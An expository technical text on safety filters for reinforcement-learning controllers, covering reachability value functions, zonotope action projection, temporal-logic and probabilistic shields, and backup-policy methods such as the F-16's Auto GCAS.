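On the grid without slipping, the filter lets a cart 10 cells away at speed 4 hold its speed, because the move takes it to 6 cells, where V = 0. Holding the speed again would take it to 2 cells, where V = −4, so the filter brakes instead. The cart is then 3 cells away at speed 3, where V is again 0.

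Wabersich and colleagues built such a filter for their inverted pendulum, whose angle and angular speed had to stay within limits. They computed V on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a laptop, and set ε to 0.02. Their filter had a larger safe set than a simple hand-designed switching filter and overrode the proposed torque less often. It still switched rapidly when the policy kept pushing towards the boundary. Each override moves the machine slightly inwards, then the policy regains control and pushes it out again, which repeatedly jolts the motors. Holding the safe action briefly after each override reduces the jolting, as does blending the safe and proposed actions near the boundary.

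Another remedy is to use V as a control barrier function. The best action never decreases V, so it satisfies the barrier condition V̇ ≥ −α(V) at every safe state, for any α. The calculation of V includes only actions within the actuators' limits, so the filter never requires more force than the machine can produce. For the continuous cart, this gives the same barrier as before, d − v²/10.

Hsu and colleagues add the requirement that V be smooth, because the barrier condition needs its gradient. V often has a kink where two manoeuvres are equally good, for example where a car heading straight for a post could swerve to either side, and the gradient does not exist there.

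### Estimating V by reinforcement learning

A learning agent could estimate V from experience, without a model of the dynamics, instead of computing it on a grid. After each step, it can use the old state, the action, the margin and the new state to move its estimate of V towards the right-hand side of the equation.

But the equation has false solutions. Suppose the margin g never drops below −10 on some grid, and V is set to −100 everywhere. The right-hand side is then the smaller of g and −100, which is −100, so the equation holds at every state, even though this V implies that failure is unavoidable from all of them. The calculation by hand avoided this problem by starting from V₀ = g, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values and can end up at a false solution.

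Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the false solutions with a discount factor β between 0 and 1:

V(x) = (1 − β)·g(x) + β·min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }.

Taking a maximum or minimum cannot enlarge the difference between two estimates, so estimates that differ by at most e at every state differ by at most βe after one update. Repeated updates bring every starting guess to the same solution, which standard learning algorithms need to converge. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, interprets β as the probability that the run continues another step.

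Discounting makes the values too optimistic because it mixes the present margin into the estimate of the worst future margin. On the grid, the state d = 5, v = 4 has a true value of −1. With β = 0.8, its discounted value is about +0.8, so a filter would treat the state as safe even though failure is unavoidable. With β = 0.99, the value is about −0.9. As β approaches 1, the solution approaches the true V, but each update corrects less of the error.

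An earlier discounted version multiplies only the future value by β. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) say that learning converges faster with the 2019 form. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposed a discounted update designed to leave the reachable set unchanged.

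Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact and numerical solutions on small problems, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Their formulation does not include disturbances. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted equation that includes a worst-case disturbance, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the discounted approach for emergency manoeuvres. The convergence proofs assume exact updates at every state. A network trained on samples only approximates V, so a filter that uses it loses the guarantee unless someone verifies the result.

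*Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) combines the learned value with the smoother barrier filter. The barrier condition needs only V and its rate of change under each action, so Kim and Kim trained one network to estimate V and another to estimate its rate of change, using recorded transitions and no model. They gradually reduced the discounting during training. If no action meets the estimated condition, the filter applies the one that raises the estimated V fastest. After training, this fallback was never needed in a million filter calls on each of three simple systems, and it was needed in 0.23% of calls on a simulated hopping robot. The filter greatly reduced failures during training but did not eliminate them, because it learns from the same runs it is supposed to protect.

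### Looking forward from the current state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analyzes the whole state space in advance. Forward reachability instead starts from the machine's current state and encloses every state it could reach over a short horizon under any allowed disturbance. If the enclosure touches no obstacle, no real trajectory does within that horizon. The enclosure must contain every reachable state, but it may also include states the machine cannot reach, which makes the method conservative.

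Many tools build these enclosures from zonotopes. A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of vectors G₁, G₂, …, Gₚ called generators, and it contains every point

c + α₁G₁ + α₂G₂ + … + αₚGₚ, with each αᵢ between −1 and 1.

In two dimensions, two generators give a parallelogram, and more generators add more sides.

Suppose sensors measure the cart's distance from the wall as 12 ± 0.1 m and its speed towards the wall as 10 ± 0.2 m/s. The zonotope has centre (12, 10) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2). If the cart coasts for 0.1 s, the centre moves to (11, 10) and the second generator becomes (−0.02, 0.2), because a faster cart ends up closer to the wall. The smallest possible distance is then 11 − 0.1 − 0.02 = 10.88 m. For linear dynamics, each step only requires multiplying the centre and generators by a matrix and adding a generator for any disturbance, so zonotopes are fast enough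 to use while the machine is running.

### Correcting actions with polynomial zonotopes

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) used forward reachability to find the safe action closest to the proposed one. They enclosed the states reachable under any available action and tracked which action leads to which states, rather than testing one action at a time. They call their filter a shield, although it does not use temporal logic.

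For example, suppose the cart is 12 m from the wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s, and holds an acceleration of 5α m/s² for two seconds, where α is between −1 and 1. Its final distance from the wall is 12 − 20 − 10α = −8 − 10α. If noise can shift this by up to 0.5 m, the cart is certain to avoid the wall only if −8.5 − 10α ≥ 0, so α can be at most −0.85. A filter would therefore change coasting (α = 0) to braking at 4.25 m/s².

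Steering and other nonlinear effects curve the reachable set, so ordinary zonotopes fit it badly. Polynomial zonotopes can follow the curve because they allow products and powers of the factors αᵢ. Kochdumper and colleagues used one group of factors for the action and another for noise and approximation errors. Wherever the reachable set meets an obstacle, the overlap gives inequalities that the action factors must satisfy for every value of the noise and error factors. A solver then searches for the nearest action that satisfies them all. It must also choose which side of each obstacle to pass, so the search is a mixed-integer program, which combines continuous quantities with discrete choices.

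The perfect filter would have let the cart coast almost 2 m farther. The correction comes early partly because the plan uses a single acceleration for two seconds. In two of their four experiments, Kochdumper and colleagues therefore divided the horizon into segments with separate actions.

One of these used a physical model racecar about half a metre long. The disturbance bound was estimated from recorded drives, and the agent was trained in surroundings similar but not identical to those of the test. The car hit an obstacle without the filter and reached its goal with it. The car's own processor took 0.14 seconds on average to compute each correction.

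The largest test covered 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The unfiltered agent collided in 10 of them and reached its goal in 1,907. With the filter, the agent never collided and reached its goal in 1,925. The filter predicted every position that other vehicles could occupy while obeying traffic rules, so its guarantee does not cover drivers who break those rules.

In a third experiment, a simulated drone had to follow a path that led partly through a forbidden region. An agent trained with the filter needed 400,000 training steps and never entered the region, even during training. An agent trained with a penalty for violations needed 2 million steps and still entered the region afterwards. Flying a drone through tunnels of random boxes was harder, and the filter intervened in 5,078 of 5,760 steps. An earlier reachability method intervened equally often but changed the commanded speed by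 1.22 m/s on average, compared with 1.13 m/s for the new method.

The basic guarantee covers only the horizon, which was 0.8 seconds in the traffic test. Suppose a filter looks one second ahead and repeats its check every half second. It lets a cart 11 m from the wall coast at 10 m/s, because the cart will still be 1 m away after a second. At the next check, the cart is 6 m away but needs 10 m to stop. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest requiring every plan to end in a safe stop, or switching to a separate emergency planner when the filter finds no safe action.

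### Later work with zonotopes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) removes the time limit on the safety guarantee by requiring all possible next states to lie inside a controlled-invariant set. A computer can check this quickly when the set of possible next states and the invariant set are both zonotopes, but engineers need to find the invariant set first.

*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses zonotopes to describe safe actions rather than states. One method finds a central safe action by fitting the largest possible zonotope inside the set of safe actions. Another method, which needs less computation, draws a line through the set at right angles to its boundary and takes the midpoint.

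For drone flight, *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) calculates zonotopes forwards and backwards from the current state, using a linear approximation of the dynamics. The result holds for the real drone only if the disturbance bound also covers the approximation error.

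## How does a shield enforce rules written in temporal logic?

Barrier functions and reachability analysis both start from a failure set described by physical quantities such as distance and speed. Some rules also depend on the past. If a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, whether it may close now depends on when it opened, which can't be determined from the current water level and valve position. Shielding handles such rules by adding the relevant part of the history to the state. An algorithm then works backwards from the violations, as in reachability analysis, on a model with finitely many states.

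Engineers write the rules in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. A formula in this logic describes a sequence of time steps. It combines statements that are true or false at each step with operators such as X ("at the next step"), G ("at every step") and F ("at some step"). Let p mean that a person is inside a robot's work cell, and s that the robot's arm is stationary. The formula

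G(p → X s)

then means that whenever a person is in the cell, the arm is stationary one step later.

This is a safety rule because any violation shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. A rule that the arm must eventually pick up a box is not a safety rule, because the arm may still succeed no matter how long it has failed to do so. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* how to build a shield for a learning agent from any safety rule in this logic.

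### The water tank as a game

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres enter each second, and between 0 and 1 litre leaves each second whether the valve is open or not. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way it has to learn. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. With one step per second, the rules are:

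- G(level > 0)
- G(level < 100)
- G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))
- G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The third formula requires a valve that closes at the next step to stay closed for the two steps after that. The fourth sets the same rule for a valve that opens.

The first stage of building the shield turns the rules into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the observations and actions one step at a time. For the valve rules, its states only need to record the current setting and whether the valve has held it for one, two, or at least three seconds. Any violation moves the automaton to an error state that it never leaves.

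A second automaton, the abstraction, describes what the tank might do. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre a second when it is closed. It needs no probabilities and can leave out the heater, but the abstraction must include everything the real tank can do.

The algorithm then pairs the states of the two automata to form a game between the controller and the environment. At each step the environment picks an observation and the controller responds with an action. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states, which matches six valve conditions at 100 levels plus two special states. One is the error state. The game enters the other when the environment behaves in a way the abstraction rules out. This counts as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer holds if the abstraction is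 wrong.

Next, the algorithm finds the winning region, which is the set of all states from which the controller can avoid the error state whatever the environment does. This is the game's maximal safe set. As with the cart on the grid, the algorithm finds it by repeatedly discarding states from which the environment can force a failure.

If the valve has to stay open for one more second, the controller has already lost at 98 litres or more, because 2 litres may flow in while none leave. With two seconds left, it has lost at 96 litres or more, and with three seconds left, at 94 or more. Opening the valve at 94 litres therefore risks an overflow that no later action can prevent. If the valve opens at 93 litres, the level can reach 99 at most in those three seconds, so the shield forbids opening it only above 93. A tank at 94 litres with its valve closed is still in the winning region, because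 the controller can leave the valve closed.

The shield must also keep the tank from running dry. Closing the valve cuts off the inflow for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may leave. From 4 litres the level falls to 1 at worst, but from 3 litres the tank could end up empty. When the level gets too low, the shield therefore opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least as much water enters as leaves.

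While the tank is running, the shield tracks the current game state and permits every action that keeps the game in the winning region whatever the next observation is. Because the game has already been solved, each check is a lookup.

### Correctness and minimal interference

The shield can be proved correct by the same induction as other safety filters, since every permitted action leads to a state that also has a permitted action. The proof assumes that the agent starts in the winning region and that the abstraction is correct.

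Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after that action using only moves that the abstraction allows. One can then construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which each of these moves has a positive probability. There, the action would create a risk of violation whatever the agent did later. A shield built only from the abstraction cannot rule this environment out, so it has to block the action.

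The result depends on the abstraction. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, the valve could safely open at 95 litres, because the level would reach 99.5 litres at most. The shield would still forbid this, because the abstraction allows for an inflow of 2 litres a second.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The post-posed version also works with an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

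When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer must decide what reward to assign to the action the agent proposed. One option is to penalize the proposed action, which teaches the agent to avoid it without any violation taking place, although the final policy may still propose unsafe actions. The other option is to assign it the reward that the replacement earned. The agent then has no reason to avoid unsafe proposals, since the shield always replaces them with safe actions. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

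Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This respects the agent's preferences better than an arbitrary replacement would, and lets the agent update its estimates for several actions at once.

To the agent, the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process, so any learning algorithm that converges on every such process also converges with a shield. The agent must be able to see the shield's state, for example how long the valve has been open, because otherwise the same observation could lead to different permitted actions. If the shield picks the replacement action itself, it must follow a fixed rule. Algorithms that have no convergence guarantee, such as most methods that use deep neural networks, do not gain one from this argument.

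### The 2017 experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated domains.

| Domain | Rules | Time to compute the shield | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in two grid worlds | Hit no wall or moving opponent; in the smaller world, stay on a bomb for at most two steps | 2 s and 0.6 s | No violations, and usually faster learning |
| Car driving around a block | Hit no wall | 2 s | No crashes, and faster learning |
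| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; with enough oxygen, do not surface without a rescued diver | Not reported | No violations, and similar scores |
| Water tank | The four rules above | Under 1 s | Best policy reached sooner |

These times are short because the games are small. The car's shield, for example, used only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. Without a shield, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the smaller grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for violations never reached the highest reward. In the larger one, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route.

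In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers from the simulator's memory. The test therefore shows that a shield can enforce such rules when it has reliable information. A real submarine with only a camera would have to estimate these quantities, so its shield could make mistakes.

### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. In a crowded warehouse this may rule out almost every movement. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead compute the risk of each action. They define it as the lowest probability of a violation after that action, assuming the agent makes the safest possible choices from then on. Their shield permits an action a if

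δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest available action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk. With δ = 1, it may only take the safest actions, and with δ = 0, it may do anything. At least one action is always available, even in a state where all of them are dangerous.

They tested this in the game *Pac-Man*, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. They first estimated how ghosts move by observing them in small mazes. They left the dots out of the model because dots affect the score but not the danger. This reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². They calculated the risk only for the next ten steps, because over an unlimited time the probability of being caught is often 1 and errors in the model add up.

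With one ghost in a small maze, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts, the agent won practically no games with or without the shield, although the shield improved its average score. The shield looked only ten steps ahead, which was not enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding the agent. Computing the largest shield took about six hours on one processor core.

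In a simulated warehouse, a forklift had to collect packages without colliding with other forklifts. Shielding only its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest, raised its success rate from 16% to 71%.

The limit on each action does not limit the total risk, because the shield calculates each action's risk on the assumption that all later choices will be the safest ones. Suppose a robot passes 20 shortcuts, each with a 10% risk of failure, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its route. If it takes one shortcut and skips the rest, its total risk is 19%, less than twice the minimum of 10%. A shield that calculates risk over the whole route with δ = 0.5 therefore permits every shortcut in turn. A robot that takes all 20 fails with a probability of 1 − 0.9²¹, or about 89%.

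### Why no shield can keep to a risk limit and allow every safe policy

A shield cannot, in general, keep the total risk within a limit of, say, 50% and block only policies that exceed it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They require that every policy stay within the limit once the shield is in place, and that the shield leave unchanged every policy that already stays within it. A classical shield meets both requirements when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, however, there is a Markov decision process with only five states in which no shield can meet both.

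With the probability of failure limited to 50%, their example is like one with two rooms. The agent starts in the left or right room at random, with equal probability, and in each room it can choose a harmless action or one that certainly leads to failure. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room, or only in the right, fails half the time, which the limit allows. A policy that takes it in both rooms always fails.

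The total risk depends on all the ways a run could go, but the shield observes only one run. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room. If it allows the action there and, for the same reason, in the right room, it also allows the policy that always fails.

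Heck and colleagues therefore consider shields that relax one demand. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the runs that did not happen. It permits every acceptable policy but cannot guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those runs. It guarantees that the agent stays within the limit but blocks many acceptable policies.

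As a compromise, a "saturated" shield keeps to the limit but permits so much that permitting anything more would break it. In the example, it could permit the fatal action in the left room and always block it in the right one. There are usually many such shields, so the designers have to decide which policies matter most.

Heck and colleagues approximate one by starting with the classical shield and going through records of what the agent tried to do. They permit each recorded choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still stays within the limit. The same procedure can run during use, as long as the shield changes only between runs. Changing it mid-run could let an unsafe policy through, as happens in the two-room example if the shield permits whichever fatal action the agent tries first.

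In a delivery drone simulation with a risk limit of 20%, a reward-seeking agent without a shield crashed in 24% of runs. The classical shield prevented all crashes but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from records allowed 66% and kept the crash rate at the limit. A variant of the earlier δ-shield allowed every choice and left the crash rate at 24%.

These shields require a model with exact probabilities. The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (le Court et al., 2025) also guarantees a limit on the total risk during and after training, when the safety-relevant part of the dynamics is known. It adds information to the agent's state and restricts the agent's actions accordingly.

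### Computing a shield while the machine runs

Solving the game for every state in advance takes too long in large environments. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues analyse only the states the agent may reach soon. For example, while a robot drives down a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each turn it could take at the end, allowing for every way other robots might move in the meantime. If the calculation isn't finished when the robot arrives, it has to wait, so the method suits machines that can safely stop.

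Sometimes the rules change. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a region it must avoid. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the area around the robot into small cells and compute a separate shield in advance for an obstacle in each cell. This avoids preparing a shield for every combination of obstacles, which would mean solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games for 400 cells.

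When the robot sees several obstacles, it combines the corresponding shields by keeping only the actions that all of them permit. Some states may then have no permitted action, for example when one shield permits only a left turn and another only a right turn. The algorithm removes these states, then the actions that could lead to them, and repeats until every remaining state has a permitted action. This gives the same result as solving the game for all the obstacles together.

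The robot also has to switch safely from one shield to the next as its view changes. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the robot's field of view as an obstacle and assume that obstacles don't move, as in the filter for exploring a building without a map. If a new shield has no safe action for the robot's current state, the robot keeps using the old one.

In simulations of a wheeled robot, preparing the individual shields took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on cell size. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. But each simulated step represented only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would need faster computation or longer steps. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, a known problem with shields.

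### When the machine cannot see its exact state

All these shields need the machine's current state as input. If the sensors are too imprecise to identify it, a shield can keep track of every state the machine might be in. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) calls this set the belief support. After each action, the shield computes which states the machine could have reached from those in the set, and discards any that do not fit the new observation. It permits an action only if the agent will still have a way to stay safe from every state in the updated set, whatever the next observation is.

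Suppose the tank's sensor reports the level only in bands of five litres. A reading of 90–94 could mean 94, so on this reading alone the shield would forbid opening the valve. But if the reading was 85–89 one second earlier and the valve was open, at most 2 litres have been added, so the level must be 90 or 91. The agent can then close the valve for three seconds and open it again, even if the sensor still reports 90–94.

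The shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model can safely include transitions that never occur. Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six grid worlds with several learning algorithms. With REINFORCE, a simple algorithm, the unshielded agent broke the rules in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, while the shielded agent never did. When they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, violations returned in large numbers. Phasing it out left only 27 violations during training and 5 afterwards.

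The number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the shield into smaller shields that limit the size of the set.

A neural network that interprets camera images may occasionally mistake almost any state for another. A belief support would then contain so many states that the shield would block nearly every action. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, therefore take into account how likely each mistake is. They use labelled images to estimate a range for the probability of each network output in each true state. The shield then calculates a range for the probability that the machine is in each state, and permits an action only if it is safe with at least a chosen probability throughout those ranges.

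In their worked example, a machine is in one of two states, and the probability of the first is between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in the first state and 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The lowest possible updated probability of the first state is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. If an action is safe only in the first state, the shield permits it when the required probability is 0.5 and blocks it when the requirement is 0.6.

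The guarantee holds only for a limited number of steps, and only if the estimated ranges contain the true error rates. Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four problems, including a taxiing aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The version with the guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing all of them, could handle larger models but lacks the same guarantee.

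## Can safe sets be found for machines with many state variables?

The grid method for computing the safety value function V stores one number for every grid point. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points, six need a trillion, and ten need 10²⁰. At four bytes per number, a grid for six variables takes up four terabytes, and one for ten takes up 400 million terabytes. Engineers call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality. Ganai and colleagues found no practical use of grids beyond six variables. A drone usually needs ten to thirteen, and a humanoid robot with 30 joints needs at least 60, an angle and a speed for each joint.

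A coarser grid doesn't help much. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) considers a ten-variable quadcopter with only 50 points per variable, which still gives almost 10¹⁷ points. At the paper's estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would take about three million years. Shields have the same problem, because each extra variable multiplies the number of states in the game.

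There are three main ways to avoid the full grid. A neural network can approximate V, a filter can use a simplified model with fewer variables, or the filter can simulate a backup policy from the current state without computing the whole safe set.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

A neural network can represent V with a fixed number of parameters. In *DeepReach*, Bansal and Tomlin (2020) trained one without any examples of correct values. They sampled random states and times, measured how badly the network's output violated the reachability equation at each, and adjusted the parameters to reduce the violation. They also made the network match the margin function at the final time, where V is known exactly, to rule out false solutions. Training began at the final time and gradually moved to earlier times.

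The equation contains the gradient of V, which standard networks represent poorly because they are piecewise linear. Bansal and Tomlin therefore used sine activation functions in their network. They tested it on the two-vehicle pursuit game, which has three state variables and a known solution. The network misclassified 0.43% of the state space by volume.

Bansal and Tomlin then described the same game with six variables, giving each vehicle its own position and heading. The accuracy was about the same, and training took 17 hours instead of 16. Training time seems to depend more on how complicated the value function V is than on the number of variables. A nine-variable game with three vehicles took 20 hours, and a ten-variable problem with two cars passing a stranded one took 25. They do not expect the method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general, and they concede that the network's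 errors make a theoretical guarantee difficult.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, added a statistical check. A learned V also defines a policy, which takes the action that raises V fastest. Lin and Bansal sampled states that the network classified as safe and simulated this policy from each one. If any run failed, they raised the threshold for calling a state safe to the highest value among the failures, then sampled again from the states above it. They stopped when a batch of N runs contained no failures, with

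N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this guarantee requires N = 75,683 samples, regardless of the number of state variables.

The check removed 26% of the learned safe set in the three-vehicle game, but it removed nothing from the set that a well-trained network learned for a car with three state variables. The check applies one threshold everywhere, so large errors in one region also shrink the set in regions where the network is accurate.

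The fraction ε applies to states drawn at random from the whole set, but a filtered machine does not visit states at random. If its policy keeps steering it towards an obstacle, the machine spends much of its time near the boundary, where small errors in V matter most. It could therefore encounter unsafe states at a rate far above ε. The simulations also included no disturbances.

### Scaling to 80 variables

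Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, do not use the gradient. When actions enter the dynamics linearly, the safest action usually sets each motor to one of its limits, as full braking does for the cart. To find the right limit, they simulate one step with the motor at its maximum and one with it at its minimum, then compare the network's values for the two resulting states. They find the worst disturbance in the same way. They train a second network to imitate these choices.

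One method trains a separate network for each short window of time, working backwards from the final time. Before moving to an earlier window, it corrects the values with simulated runs and freezes them so that later training cannot change them.

The largest test of the method had 80 state variables, one of which could not be controlled but influenced the other 79. The problem splits into small parts with a known solution, so the method's error can be measured directly. Of the states that cannot reach the goal, the method wrongly classified 2.1% as able to reach it, and it almost never made the opposite mistake. A competing reinforcement learning method misclassified 26% of the states that cannot reach the goal and 79% of those that can. But a successor to DeepReach was about as accurate as the new method. Success on a problem that splits into small parts is also weak evidence of how the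 method would perform on a robot whose joints all affect each other.

A harder test used a simulated drone with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate. The learned safe set covered 3.7% of the state space, and nearly all of it passed a statistical check that allowed at most 1% of its states to be unsafe. Neither competing method produced a set that passed. The learned set is small mainly because gravity makes it impossible to stay within the speed limits from most random states. But it also left out about a fifth of the states from which the method's own policy succeeded.

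Feng and colleagues also trained a filter for a racing car with more than 16,000 inputs. Most of these are the pixels of a 128 × 128 overhead image that shows the track edges around the car, while the car's own motion still involves only a few variables. In simulation, the filtered car never collided on familiar or new tracks. Without the filter, it collided in 56% of runs on familiar tracks and 48% on new ones. A small physical car completed ten laps without a collision when filtered, but collided three times in its first lap without the filter.

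None of these results proves that the learned set is safe. The drone has a statistical assurance, and the evidence for the racing car consists of test drives. The method also allows each motor to run only at its lower or upper limit, so even with a perfect network it would not converge to the exact V of a machine that acts in steps.

### Models with fewer variables

The state variables of some machines can be split into groups and analysed separately without losing accuracy. When a quadcopter is almost level, its forward motion depends on four variables (position, speed, tilt and tilt rate), its sideways motion on another four, and its vertical motion on two. Herbert and colleagues computed a safe set for each group. The four-variable grids had about six million points each, and the calculation took a few hours. When they started from a coarse grid and refined it, the calculation took under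 five minutes.

The result is exact only if the parts do not affect each other, or affect each other only in certain ways. The quadcopter meets this requirement as long as it tilts only slightly, so the method would not suit a drone that performs flips.

Splitting a problem into parts that interact can make unsafe states look safe. In the three-vehicle game, one vehicle chases two others. Engineers usually analyse each pair separately and combine the unsafe states. But either evader's escape route from the pursuer may lead it into the other evader. Bansal and Tomlin found states where the pursuer could force the evaders to collide with each other, although every pairwise analysis classified these states as safe.

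For legged robots, engineers can use a reduced-order model that leaves out most of the body. For example, they can treat a humanoid's centre of mass as a point moving across the floor, with two variables for position and two for velocity, which is few enough for a grid to handle. The filter then corrects the commanded walking velocity, and a lower-level controller moves the joints so that the body follows the corrected velocity.

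The guarantee then depends on how well the lower controller follows the commands. If the real centre of mass always stays within 0.2 m of the point in the model, and no part of the body extends more than 0.5 m from the centre of mass, the filter must keep the point at least 0.7 m from every wall. Engineers can measure the tracking error in tests, but the largest error they observe may not be the largest possible. The four-variable model also leaves out balance. A sudden stop that keeps the point away from a wall could make the robot fall over, so the filter must issue only commands that the lower controller can follow while keeping the robot upright.

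### Simulating a backup policy

A filter doesn't need the whole safe set in advance if it simulates a backup policy from the next state. That state is safe if the simulated machine avoids every failure and, within a time limit T, reaches a small set already known to be safe.

For the cart, the backup policy is full braking and the known safe set is every state where the cart is at rest in front of the wall. If T is long enough, the states that pass are exactly those with d ≥ v²/10. A short T also rules out high speeds at any distance, as short plans did in Hess and colleagues' predictive filter.

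Each check requires one simulation, and the computation this takes grows far more slowly with the number of variables than a grid does. However, the filter accepts only states from which this particular backup policy works. If a car's backup policy is to brake in a straight line, the filter will reject states from which the car could avoid an accident only by swerving.

At every step, predictive filters of that kind search for a safe plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one, instead of relying on a fixed backup policy. If the search fails, the machine can carry out the rest of its previous plan. The search can find a swerve where braking would fail. But it has to choose many future actions at once, and for a complicated machine it may be slow or miss a safe plan that exists.

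Model predictive shielding uses a fixed backup policy. The filter simulates the learned policy for one step and the backup policy after that (Kim, Menon and colleagues, *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, 2026). If the simulation ends safely, the learned policy may act for that step. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. Although the method is called shielding, it involves no temporal logic.

The US Air Force has used a similar system, without machine learning, since 2014. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detects when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. The human pilot takes the place of the learned policy, and the pull-up is the backup policy. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when needed to prevent a collision, and Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic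 Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of aircraft.

### When the backup policy is more dangerous than carrying on

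These filters can intervene even when the learned policy is safe. Suppose a car is driving along a clear lane, and its backup policy is to move to an empty lane two lanes over. If another car is alongside in the lane between, that manoeuvre would cause a collision. Model predictive shielding may then reject the learned policy because the backup would fail after the next step, although the car could drive on and change lanes later.

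A method called gatekeeper tries many switching times to find the longest period for which the car can follow the learned policy and still switch safely to the backup policy. Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts, as long as the switching times it tries include the next step. In their highway simulation, the ordinary controller drove the car all of the time under gatekeeper but only 67.5% of the time under model predictive shielding.

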